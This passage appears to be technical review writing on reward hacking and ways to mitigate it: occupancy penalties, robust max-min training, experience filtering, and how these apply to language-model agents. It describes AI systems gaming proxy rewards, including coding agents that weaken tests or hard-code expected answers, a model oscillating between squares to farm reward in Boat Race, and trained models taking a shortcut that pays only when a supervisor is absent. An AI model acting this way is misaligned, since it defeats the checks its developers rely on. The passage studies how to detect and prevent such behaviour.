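ORPO only approximates the objective in the theorem, so experiments are needed to show how well it works. In every environment that Laidlaw and colleagues simulated, the best occupancy penalty led to more true reward than the best action-distribution penalty. But they chose each penalty's coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a designer cannot do.

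### Environments and reference policies

The experiments used the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulators and the tomato grid world. The same paper also describes training a language model, which the next section covers. In the three simulators, the reference policy was a neural network trained to copy existing behavior. The traffic network copied a standard mathematical model of human driving, and the glucose network copied a feedback controller tuned by the simulator's designers. The pandemic network copied a mix of hand-written strategies and strategies governments had used.

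The tomato reference policy is less realistic because Laidlaw and colleagues trained it on the true reward, and a designer who could do that would not need a proxy. They then made it act at random 10 percent of the time to leave room for improvement. They also tuned the training settings so that agents without a penalty would exploit their proxies. This makes penalties easier to compare, but the results can't show how often hacking occurs in ordinary training.

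For each penalty and coefficient, they trained five agents with different random seeds and took the median true reward. The table shows each penalty's result at its best coefficient. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and higher (less negative) is better.

| | Tomato | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.86 | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| No penalty | 2.35 | −57.4 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
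| Action KL | 6.33 | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Action chi-squared | 6.24 | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| State occupancy KL | 7.62 | −1.47 | −58.4 | −10.24 |
| State occupancy chi-squared | 9.07 | −2.18 | −54.3 | −10.68 |
| State-action occupancy KL | 7.32 | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.73 |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | 9.17 | −1.15 | −47.5 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | 8.54 | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

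The glucose results are the strongest evidence for occupancy penalties. None of the 21 action-penalty settings produced a median above the reference policy's, but the chi-squared state-action penalty closed 86 percent of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward.

In the pandemic simulator, the best occupancy penalty closed only 21 percent of that gap. The proxy reward there leaves out the political cost of some decisions, and a penalty can keep an agent from doing much worse without teaching it about that missing cost.

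Occupancy penalties have a smaller advantage in the traffic environment. The action penalties already did well there, and the state-only chi-squared penalty did worse than either of them. This may be partly because both traffic rewards include a term for acceleration, which depends on the cars' actions, so the state-only theorem may not apply. That can't be the whole explanation, because the state-only KL penalty reached −1.47. The coefficients tested may also have been too far apart. At the next weaker setting, the state-only chi-squared agents had a median of −42.2, so a better coefficient could lie between the two settings.

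For state-action occupancy, chi-squared divergence outperformed KL divergence in all four environments, even though the KL coefficient was chosen from about twice as many options. For state occupancy, each divergence performed better in two environments. The evidence for penalizing occupancy is therefore stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared divergence to do it.

In the tomato grid world, two of the penalized agents scored higher than the agent trained on the true reward, so that agent's score is not the highest possible. Unlike in the simulators, training in the grid world did not start from a copy of the reference policy. The penalty may have helped the agent explore by drawing it toward the places where the reference policy waters tomatoes.

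### How the result depends on the coefficient

The theorem's coefficient, σ̃√(1 − r²), is a multiple of σ̃, the proxy's standard deviation. A designer can estimate σ̃ without knowing the true reward, so the next table shows the median true reward for the chi-squared state-action penalty with the coefficient set to different multiples of σ̃.

| λ/σ̃ | Tomato | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
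| 0.01 | 0.53 | −59.1 | −164.0 | −27.16 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | −58.2 | −127.0 | −11.17 |
| 0.05 | 9.04 | −54.4 | −93.3 | −11.65 |
| 0.1 | 9.16 | −1.35 | −55.2 | −12.02 |
| 0.2 | 9.17 | −1.15 | −47.5 | −12.18 |
| 0.5 | 8.61 | −1.38 | −50.9 | −12.34 |
| 1 | 7.99 | −1.85 | −113.3 | −12.20 |

At 0.2σ̃, the median agent did better than the reference policy in all four environments, though only barely in the pandemic simulator. This suggests that one setting could work for very different tasks, but the pattern was found in these same results, so it needs to be tested in new environments. The theorem's recommended penalty equals 0.2σ̃ only when the correlation r is about 0.98. For a worse proxy, 0.2σ̃ is weaker than the guarantee requires.

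The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the theorem. At λ = σ̃, no policy can score higher than the reference policy, so a well-trained agent should stay close to it. But the median agent did better than the reference policy in three environments and much worse in glucose. With an even stronger KL penalty on state-action occupancy, the glucose median fell to −127.3. The likely cause is discriminator error, which a large coefficient magnifies until it outweighs the proxy reward.

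Medians also hide failures in individual runs. At 0.1σ̃ in traffic, the median was −1.35 but the standard deviation was 30. Traffic runs that hack usually end near −58 and the others end near −1, so two hacking agents out of five would produce a spread this large. A designer who trained only one agent at this setting would have faced a substantial risk of hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested two details of the algorithm, using the best chi-squared coefficients. Raising or lowering the limit on the penalty at each step by a factor of ten made little difference. In the pandemic simulator, where the usual limit of 0.1 seemed low enough to undermine the theorem, the median moved only from −10.68 to −10.73 with a limit of 1. Removing the limit caused numerical errors that stopped training. Updating the policy before the discriminator made results slightly worse, most clearly in the pandemic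 simulator, where the median fell to −11.51.

### Choosing a coefficient without the true reward

The March 2024 version of the paper proposes a way to choose the coefficient without seeing the true reward. The designer trains agents at a range of coefficients and measures each agent's divergence from the reference policy. As the coefficient increases, the divergence falls, and the designer picks the value at which it falls most from the previous one. The idea is that an abrupt fall marks the point where the agent stops hacking. These are the results for KL penalties:

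| | Tomato | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.86 | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Action | 4.59 | −55.1 | −459.9 | −23.10 |
| State occupancy | 6.89 | −1.34 | −158.7 | −10.60 |
| State-action occupancy | 6.84 | −1.25 | −181.6 | −11.88 |

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that occupancy penalties chosen this way come close to the best results. This holds in three environments but not in the glucose environment, where both occupancy penalties left patients with more than twice the reference policy's health risk. In that environment, true reward rises gradually with the coefficient, so the largest fall in divergence can occur at a coefficient well below the one needed to stop the hacking. Even in the traffic environment, the spread of the state-occupancy results suggests that one of the five agents hacked.

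The rule did much worse with action penalties, and its choice led to less true reward than the reference policy in every environment. A sharp fall in action KL seems to be a weak indicator of when hacking stops, which fits the finding that action KL is the poorer detector.

In three environments, the best KL occupancy penalties also beat the ideal form of early stopping described earlier. The exception was the pandemic simulator, where early stopping reached −9.18, better than any penalty in either version of the paper. Early stopping's results there varied widely between seeds, but they suggest that agents passed through useful policies before they began hacking, and that the penalties kept agents from reaching those policies.

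### Training away from a known hack

Sometimes a designer has no trusted policy but does have an example of a hack. Laidlaw and colleagues tried using the example in reverse. They first trained an agent without a penalty until it hacked, and then trained a second agent with a bonus for differing from the first:

maximize J(π, R̃) + λ D(μ, μ_hack),

where D is the KL divergence from the hacking policy's occupancy μ_hack. For comparison, they also gave a bonus for differing in action probabilities. The table shows the results from the 2024 version.

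| | Tomato | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking policy | 2.35 | −57.4 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Action bonus | 1.98 | −58.2 | −10.4 | −8.35 |
| State occupancy bonus | 5.32 | −1.10 | −186.1 | −14.28 |
| State-action occupancy bonus | 5.59 | −1.07 | −93.2 | −14.23 |

The paper concludes that the occupancy bonuses consistently avoid reward hacking while the action bonus does not. The occupancy agents improved on the hacking policy in every environment, but they beat the reference policy only in traffic. The action bonus failed in the tomato and traffic environments but gave the best results in the glucose and pandemic environments.

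The glucose result for the action bonus looks too good, because the agent's health risk is less than a quarter of that of the agent trained on the true reward. The run lengths are worth checking, since a sum of negative rewards looks better when a run ends early. Nine other coefficients gave almost the same median but had standard deviations above 80,000, so at least one of the five agents at each coefficient must have done far worse.

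Rewarding an agent for differing from a known hacking policy has a basic weakness, because most of the ways to differ from a bad policy are not good. Unlike a trusted reference policy, a known hack gives the agent no behavior to stay close to. KL divergence makes this worse, since it has no upper limit and gives the largest bonuses for states that the hacking policy hardly ever visits. In the traffic environment, two of the stronger coefficients for the state occupancy bonus led to true rewards below −200,000, more than three times as bad as the hack the agents were avoiding.

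### Training against the worst compatible reward

ORPO's objective is a lower bound on the true return, but a tighter bound is possible. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives the exact worst case and trains the agent to improve that instead.

The method starts from an uncertainty set, which contains every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy over the reference policy's visits, along with a fixed mean and standard deviation there. The agent looks for the policy whose return is highest under the least favorable reward in the set:

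maximize over π the minimum over R of J(π, R).

Fixing the mean and standard deviation loses nothing, because changing them shifts or rescales every policy's worst case in the same way.

The inner minimum has a formula. Let G be the policy's gain in proxy return over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy. The worst possible gain in true return, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

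rG − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

The paper derives this with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation is possible. Any standardized true reward in the set can be written as rZ̃ + √(1 − r²)W, where Z̃ is the standardized proxy and W is an unknown part with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with Z̃. If we treat the relative change in occupancy as a vector, its squared length is χ², and G² of that lies along the proxy. Only the remaining component, with squared length χ² − G², can have a nonzero inner product with W, and the worst W points opposite to that component.

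ORPO's bound on the same quantity is (G − √(1 − r²)√χ²)/r. It penalizes the whole change in occupancy, while the max-min formula penalizes only the part that the proxy gain does not account for. In terms of the angles from the previous section, the max-min value is √χ² cos(φ + θ). Both this value and ORPO's bound are positive exactly when φ + θ is below 90 degrees, so the two methods identify the same policies as guaranteed improvements and differ only in how they rank them.

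The work-idle-glitch agent has only three states, so its uncertainty set contains two rewards, up to shifting and rescaling. One is the true reward (1 for working, 0 for idling, −1 for the glitch). The other is the implausible alternative from before, which gives 0, 1 and 23. If the agent can divide its time freely, the max-min policy works 92.3 percent of the time and spends 7.7 percent in the glitch, for a true return of 0.85. ORPO's best policy spends 9.4 percent in the glitch and has a true return of 0.81.

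The improvement is small because both methods guard against the same implausible reward. The honest policy, which replaces idling with work, still fails the max-min test. Its worst-case loss is 0.04, compared with 0.05 for ORPO.

A second version of the method rules out such rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. For traffic, the features might be commute time, speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. The worst-case reward is then a short list of weights, which a designer can read to see where a policy is vulnerable. A large weight on acceleration, for example, would mean that the policy does badly if smooth driving matters more than it does in the proxy. However, the solution first mixes the features to make them uncorrelated and then requires nonnegative weights on the mixtures, which is not the same as requiring nonnegative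 weights on the original features.

The paper compares the basic and feature-based max-min methods with ORPO, training five agents per method. The basic policies had the highest worst-case returns over all correlated rewards, followed by the feature-based ones. The feature-based policies did better than the basic ones when the worst case covered only weighted sums of the proxy's features. Both remained competitive with ORPO on the true reward. When the evaluation used features that appear only in the true reward, the basic method's results barely changed, but the feature-based method lost much of its advantage, so the benefit of using features depends on having the right list of them.

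These comparisons favor the max-min methods, which train on the quantity that the evaluation measures. The worst-case figures also leave out trajectories with states and actions the reference policy never visits, although the paper reports how much time each policy spends there. The theory sets no limit on how bad the true reward could be for those states and actions, so the reported worst cases are not the worst possible.

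A broader, more informative test used 1,000 random sets of feature weights at each of several values of the correlation r, and measured the mean and variance of each finished policy's return. In traffic and the pandemic simulator, basic max-min had the highest mean and lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The feature-based version did best at r of about 0.3 in traffic and 0.7 to 0.9 in the pandemic simulator. At low correlations, the methods' means were closer together and their variances were higher, as expected when the proxy carries little information.

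ORPO's original implementation updated the discriminator only a few times per round, so the discriminator underestimated how unusual some states were. ORPO agents with a better-trained discriminator had higher worst-case returns and spent much less time in states that the reference policy never visited. But better estimates need a lot of data. The paper's bound on the error of the estimated occupancy ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound can take 16 times as many samples.

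The max-min method still requires a value for r. The paper tried several and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.4 for tomato, 0.7 for the pandemic simulator and 0.9 for glucose. Unlike the selection in the ORPO experiments, this does not use the true reward. But comparing worst-case returns is fair only if every policy is evaluated at the same r, because assuming a higher r raises the worst-case return of any policy that earns more proxy reward than the reference, even if the assumption is wrong.

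### Testing whether any coefficient can work

Opryshko and colleagues tested whether any coefficient would rank an ideal policy above both a frozen reference policy and a hacking one. They trained the frozen policy in a version of each grid world where the hack was impossible.

Each policy scores J − λD, where J is its proxy return and D is its divergence from the frozen policy. The ideal policy (O) must outscore both the frozen policy (F), so J_O − λD_O > J_F, and the hacking policy (H), so J_O − λD_O > J_H − λD_H. If the hacking policy is farther from the frozen policy than the ideal one, λ must lie between (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O) and (J_O − J_F)/D_O, the range stated earlier. If they are equally far away, λ cancels out of the second inequality, so the penalty cannot help. If the hacking policy is closer, no positive λ satisfies the second inequality unless the ideal policy has the higher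 proxy return.

The paper gives the lower limit of the range as an upper limit. This mistake is probably only in the text, because the test would have succeeded far more often with the printed inequality than it did. A small enough λ would have passed whenever the hacking policy earned more proxy reward than the ideal one and the ideal one earned more than the frozen one.

No coefficient worked in any run in Rocks and Diamonds, the environment with the switch. In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward but can earn a false reward of 5 by pressing a cell that moves it down. The results there depended heavily on how the experimenter added randomness to the policies. When the policies acted randomly on 5 percent of steps, some coefficient worked in six runs with the square root of chi-squared and in four with KL. When they chose actions with probabilities that rose smoothly with estimated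 value, no coefficient worked in any run.

An empty range can result from the proxy reward, even if occupancy measures distance well. If the ideal policy earns no more proxy reward than the frozen one, the proxy gives the agent no reason to prefer the ideal policy, and the first inequality fails for every positive λ and every divergence.

The work-idle-glitch agent shows how much it matters that training can produce policies beyond the three tested. The range found earlier for its reference, honest and hacking policies was 0.43 to 0.49 with the square root of chi-squared. The same calculation with KL divergence gives a wider range, 1.05 to 2.14, so KL appears to be the safer choice.

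Training reverses that conclusion. If the agent can divide its time freely, every coefficient in the KL range gives a true return below the reference policy's 0.59, while every coefficient in the chi-squared range gives one between 0.60 and 0.74. The theorem's coefficient, 0.57, fails the test because the honest policy ranks below the reference, yet training with it gives a true return of 0.81. Passing the test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding reward hacking.

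The test also requires more than the theorem guarantees. ORPO guarantees that a policy scoring above the reference policy is a true improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the best possible policy will score highest. An empty range therefore means that the penalty would rule out the ideal policy, but an agent trained with it would not necessarily hack.

### Filtering experience instead

Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative that does not penalize distance from a reference policy. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) decides which experiences an agent may learn from. The agent first learns to predict rewards and long-term returns from data that contain no hacking. After that, whenever a reward differs noticeably from the prediction, MCVL takes these steps:

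1. Make two copies of the agent, and train one with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates (5,000 by default in the grid worlds).
2. Run both copies and score their behavior with the agent's current predictions of reward and return.
3. Keep the experience if including it did not lower the score. Otherwise, discard it and restart the environment.

In Box Moving, the copy that learns from the false reward starts pushing the box down. This copy scores lower because the agent's current predictions still give higher scores to moving the box up, so MCVL discards the experience. The long training in step 1 is necessary because the two copies behave almost identically after a single update. A version that compared them at that point did not reliably prevent hacking.

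MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. In one robot task, an arm could earn a bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps instead of reaching its target. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual on the robot tasks.

Much of this success may come from the hack-free data. Opryshko and colleagues also trained agents on the reward predictions learned from those data, without updating the predictions or filtering any experience. These simpler agents matched the ones trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In one of the other two, the tomato grid world, MCVL also used a model of the environment that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. The clearest evidence that the filter itself matters therefore comes only from the environment with the forbidden shortcut.

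MCVL needs trusted data, though not a trusted policy. For the robot tasks, data from random behavior was enough because it almost never included the hack. For the grid worlds, the researchers built versions without the hack, which a designer can do only after learning what the hack is. The method also cannot correct a flaw already in the starting data. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the starting data include rewards for boosts, the agent's predictions will assign value to them too, and the filter will have no basis for rejecting the experiences that lead to the hack.

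## Occupancy analysis of language-model agents

In the experiments so far, the agents' states were easy to define, such as a square on a grid or a patient's glucose level. A language model reads and writes text, and there are several ways to define its state. The choice of definition determines whether an occupancy penalty differs from the usual KL penalty, and whether an analyst can see a hack in the states the model visits.

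### What counts as a state

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes two ways to define the model's states and actions. In the first, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. In the second, the state is the prompt alone and the action is the whole response, so each run lasts a single step.

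An agent that uses tools also receives text it did not write, such as the output of a command. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) divides a run into turns. Within a turn, each new token just extends the text, and the environment responds only when the turn ends. The text shows the agent only part of the condition of the computer it is using. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) treats that condition as the state and the text as an observation of it.

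If the state is the full text so far, no state can occur twice in a run, because the text only gets longer. Different runs also rarely share a state beyond the prompt, so counting visits is useless. The hall with two rooms had the same problem once the state recorded every trip, but the problem is more severe for a language model, which has thousands of options at every token instead of two at each choice. The alternative is to use a summary of the text as the state, but the result then depends on which summary is chosen.

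### One coding agent, five descriptions

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug so that a program passes its tests. The reference agent uses 40 percent of its commands to read files, 30 percent to run tests and 30 percent to edit. The edits are split between fixing the source code (29 percent of all commands) and adding new tests (1 percent). The mix is the same throughout a run, so the discount factor doesn't change these percentages.

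Three trained agents divide their time between reading, testing and editing in the same way but make different edits:

- One weakens the existing tests with 20 percent of its commands and fixes source code with 10 percent.
- Another writes the expected answers directly into the source code with 20 percent, fixes source code with 9 percent and adds tests with 1 percent.
- An honest agent adds new tests with 20 percent and fixes source code with 10 percent.

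The table gives each agent's total variation from the reference agent under five descriptions of its behavior.

| What the description records | Weakens tests | Hard-codes answers | Adds tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool used | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool and type of file | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Tool, type of file and purpose of the edit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Whether the edit is a cheat | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
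| Full text so far, estimated by counting | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

A log of the tools used shows no change. Adding the file type flags the agent that weakens tests, but it flags the honest agent just as strongly and misses the hard-coded answers. When the description includes the purpose of each edit, all three agents look about equally unusual, and a person has to read the edits to see which changes are bad. Only the fourth description separates the cheats from the honest agent, and only someone who can already recognize a cheat can write it. Counting full texts would give a distance near 1 even between two batches of long runs from the reference agent.

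An analyst could let a program group similar stretches of transcript instead of choosing the categories by hand. But if the program groups edits by vocabulary, a hard-coded answer may be grouped with a real fix.

### Full histories make the two KL penalties equivalent

With full-text states, an occupancy penalty based on KL divergence is the usual action-distribution penalty with a different coefficient. In general, the occupancy KL is at most A / (1 − γ), where A is the action KL. The proof of this bound can lose information by discarding everything before the current state and action, and by averaging over time steps.

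Neither step loses anything if the state is the full history, including the prompt, every earlier action and every tool output. The current state then contains everything that came before it. Each history also has a fixed length, so it can occur only at one time step, and averaging never mixes histories from different steps. The limit is therefore exact:

occupancy KL = A / (1 − γ). Tool outputs can be random and can depend on files the agent has never opened, as long as both policies face the same environment.

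Laidlaw and colleagues prove the same equality for deterministic environments in which only one sequence of actions leads to each state. These conditions cover a model writing a response to a fixed prompt. The proof above does not require determinism, only that each state contain its own history.

At γ = 0.99, an occupancy penalty with coefficient λ therefore equals an action-distribution penalty with coefficient 100λ. The program can calculate this penalty from the token probabilities, so training a discriminator to estimate it would only add error.

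Laidlaw and colleagues write that the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for today's single-turn chat but "will likely diverge" once developers train agents on long conversations and tool use. They are right about chat. If the whole response is one action, γ is effectively zero and the equivalence holds for every f-divergence. But tool use and extra turns will not make the two KL penalties diverge as long as the state is the full text.

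Language-model training often uses no discount, which changes the formula slightly. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) defines the penalty as the expected log ratio of whole-trajectory probabilities under the two policies. For T actions, this equals K₀ + … + K_{T−1}, where Kᵢ is again the expected KL divergence between the policies' action probabilities at step i. If occupancy is a plain average over the T steps, the occupancy KL is instead the sum of (1 − i/T)Kᵢ. The first action has weight 1 and the last has weight 1/T, because an early change alters every later history. A program can compute both penalties from action probabilities alone.

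### Merged states and other divergences

Merging states can remove the penalty for harmless changes in wording. Suppose the coding agent writes 300 tokens around each edit and its wording has drifted from the reference agent's by 0.01 nats per token, or 3 nats in total. Suppose it also edits the tests half the time, while the reference agent would do so 1 percent of the time, which adds 1.6 nats. On full histories, the wording accounts for about two-thirds of the penalty for this step. A description that records only which file the agent edits removes the 3 nats for wording and keeps the 1.6 for editing the tests.

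*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) similarly splits the token-level KL penalty into one part for the wording of each step and one for the decision. With 100 to 500 tokens per step, it estimates that wording outweighs decisions by about two orders of magnitude. This assumes that a decision shifts the log ratio about as much as an ordinary token does. In the coding example, the decision contributes 160 times as much as a token, so wording still accounts for most of the penalty, but outweighs the decision only by a factor of two.

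The table of coding agents shows a drawback of merging states. A penalty based on file type would not penalize the agent for hard-coding answers.

The other way to get a real difference is to change the divergence from KL, which adds up from token to token, to chi-squared, which compounds. If the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' probabilities is 0.01 at every token, the average per token is 0.01 however long the text is. But the divergence between the distributions of whole texts is 1.01ⁿ − 1 after n tokens, which is 1.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000.

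At γ = 0.99, the full-history occupancy chi-squared in this example is 100, while the occupancy KL is about 0.5 nats. If the divergence per token were 0.0102 instead of 0.01, the occupancy chi-squared would be infinite. The penalty that worked best in the glucose simulator is therefore impractical for long texts unless the designer first merges states or treats a short response as a single action.

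### The chat experiment

Laidlaw and colleagues did the latter in their language-model experiment. The reference policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example responses. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. They trained five models for each combination of penalty and coefficient. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each trained model's responses to the reference policy's, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

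| | Median true reward | Standard deviation | Median win rate | Range of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 | 52.8% | 52.0–54.0% |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 | 51.5% | 11.9–53.8% |
| Reference policy | 16.37 | – | – | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 | – | – |

Either penalty prevents the collapse that occurs without one. The medians for chi-squared and KL differ by 0.13, which is less than the spread among the KL runs, so the experiment is weak evidence that chi-squared leads to better responses. It is stronger evidence that chi-squared is more reliable, because one of the five KL runs hacked the proxy and won only 12 percent of its comparisons.

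Chi-squared was also easier to tune. It beat the reference policy at five of the nine coefficients tested, which span a hundredfold range, while KL did so at two neighboring ones. That helps a designer who has to guess the coefficient.

The 8-billion-parameter reward model is an imperfect standard for these comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues did not report a policy trained on it directly, because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimization. Because each response is a single action, the experiment compares two divergences and cannot show whether occupancy penalties help language models.

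### KL penalties in current training

Training on human preferences still normally includes a KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the reference policy is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, and that the penalty is used because the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also presents this objective as standard.

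Practice is more varied when the reward comes from a test or an automatic check. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for such training, samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a model for catalyst research, adds a KL penalty to GRPO to prevent damaged language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs".

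Its penalty averages the log ratio over the tokens of a response instead of summing it. This choice is like the one between A and A/(1 − γ). With an average, one suspicious decision adds a tenth as much to the penalty in a response of 1,000 tokens as in one of 100, so a model can dilute the penalty by writing more.

The loss printed in *CatalyticMLLM* also has a more basic flaw. The reference model's log probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters, so they vanish when the loss is differentiated with respect to those parameters. As written, the penalty therefore does not pull the policy toward the reference model. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward before the policy update avoids the problem.

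*EPO* (2025) trains agents on text-based household tasks and science experiments that take many turns, with a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. Its basic multi-turn loss limits how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, but does not penalize distance from a fixed reference policy, so drift can accumulate. If the probability of an action rises by 20 percent at each update, it grows more than a hundredfold in 26 updates.

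These are research recipes, and they do not show how common either practice is at the leading laboratories.

### Language models in gridworlds

In a grid world, the agent's position is an obvious choice of summary. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, the 2017 collection that includes the tomato-watering environment. The prompt showed the grid, the symbol for the agent and the four possible moves, but did not describe the goal or the reward. Each run lasted at most 50 steps, and the model saw its last four steps.

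In the Boat Race environment, the agent moves around a ring of eight squares, some of which have arrows. The observed reward favors crossing an arrow square in the correct direction. It is a proxy for the true, hidden reward, which measures progress around the track.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
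| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

Çağatan and Zhao plotted which square the agent occupied at each step. In the run they show for GPT-5-mini, the agent moves back and forth between two squares after step 36, collecting the arrow's reward each time. At steps 39 and 40, it writes in its reasoning that it has been oscillating, but continues. Qwen3-235B-Thinking goes steadily around the track.

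The occupancy measure shows the difference clearly. An agent that completes laps spends an eighth of its time in each square, while one stuck in the loop spends half its time in each of two squares, so the total variation distance between them is 0.75. An agent circling the wrong way would have the same state occupancy as one completing laps, so the analyst should also include actions. The gap between observed and hidden reward would not have revealed the loop, because GPT-5-mini's hidden reward is higher than its observed reward.

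It is less clear that GPT-5-mini was pursuing the reward, since the prompt did not describe one. Part of the problem may be that the models did not know the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without being told. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5-mini's hidden reward only to 21.2.

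Training gives stronger evidence because the reward shapes the behavior directly. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01. In Boat Race, all four sizes converged on the back-and-forth loop. At the two largest sizes, observed reward reached about 22 while hidden reward ended near 0, although the 14-billion-parameter run stopped before it had fully converged.

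The paper attributes this to a lack of exploration, since the models found the loop immediately and never tried a lap. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking's laps earned an observed reward of only 24, compared with 22 for the loop. Even a model that tried both would have had little reason to prefer laps, so better exploration alone might not have fixed the problem.

Çağatan and Zhao also conclude that training fails to improve hidden reward, but their own figures show that it improved. In Boat Race, the 7-billion-parameter model's hidden reward rose from −23 to about 0. In Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut reduces observed reward only when a supervisor is present, the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden reward rose from −62.5 to about 25, with an observed reward of about 40. Training opened a gap between the two rewards, but both rose. If the untrained model is the reference policy, this isn't reward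 hacking under the correlated-proxy definition.

The choice of reference policy also matters for penalties. A strong penalty toward the untrained model would have kept the agent close to behavior even worse than the loop. Occupancy regularization would need a reference policy that already completes laps, at least sometimes.

Several changes to training made little difference. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it, and a longer history did not help. A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the models' output incoherent. GiGPO, an algorithm that compares actions taken from the same state in different runs, changed nothing in Absent Supervisor or in a navigation task. The comparison is possible only because grid positions recur.

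### A safe score from a misunderstanding

Another environment in the collection, Safe Interruptibility, has a tile that may shut the agent down before it reaches its goal. The hidden reward favors agents that do not avoid or disable the interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden reward of 41.27, about the maximum, and an observed reward of −1.64.

The model's written reasoning shows that it walked straight onto the interruption tile because it mistook the letter I, which marks the tile, for an item to collect. When the shutdown came, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The score measured the behavior correctly, but it was not evidence that the model would accept a shutdown it recognized.

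No occupancy measure could distinguish this agent from one that understood the tile and accepted the interruption, because both visit the same squares. An experimenter could tell them apart by explaining what the tile does, or replacing the letter with a symbol that doesn't look like an item, and seeing whether the agent still walks across it. Reading the agent's reasoning was quicker here, but that works only when a model writes down the belief that drives its behavior.

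### Inferring a reward from a tuned model

The gridworld study used rewards that were known in advance. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to infer the reward that an already tuned language model was tuned to optimize. They need responses from the tuned model and from the baseline model before tuning, but not the reward model or the training records.

The method assumes that tuning found the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. The reward for a response y to a prompt x then has the same form as in DPO:

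R(x, y) = β log( π_tuned(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

To estimate this, Beigi and colleagues show a network one response from the tuned model and four from the baseline, and train it to pick out the tuned model's response. The score that does this best is the log ratio in the formula, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. ORPO's discriminator estimates the same log ratio, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. The inferred reward therefore describes what tuning changed. Reading it as the objective requires assuming that tuning was optimal, since any accidental side effect of training would also look like a preference.

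Beigi and colleagues checked the method on models tuned with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards were higher for the same response in 84 to 88 percent of response pairs.

They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. These won 46 to 49 percent of comparisons with the original tuned models, where 50 percent would mean no detectable difference. The paper treats the small KL divergences from the tuned models, 0.021 to 0.034, as further evidence of a close match. This evidence is weaker in light of a related test, where the baseline's own divergence was only 0.046 and training on the inferred reward removed about half of it. The new models give responses of similar quality, but they are not close copies of the tuned models.

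Beigi and colleagues next look for the parts of the inferred reward that encourage hacking. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network that computes this reward. The autoencoder is a second network that breaks the first one's internal representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because the reward network's last layer is linear, the reward for a response is a sum of contributions from these features.

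An analyst then supplies about 100 to 500 examples of hacked responses. The method flags a feature if it adds to the reward on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For models that had learned to write needlessly long answers, it flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as restatement and unnecessary caveats.

The table shows the AUROC for detecting hacked responses using the total contribution of the flagged features. It compares this method with using the proxy reward or a simple rule designed for each problem.

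| | Flagged features | Proxy reward | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimized synthetic reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Needless length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
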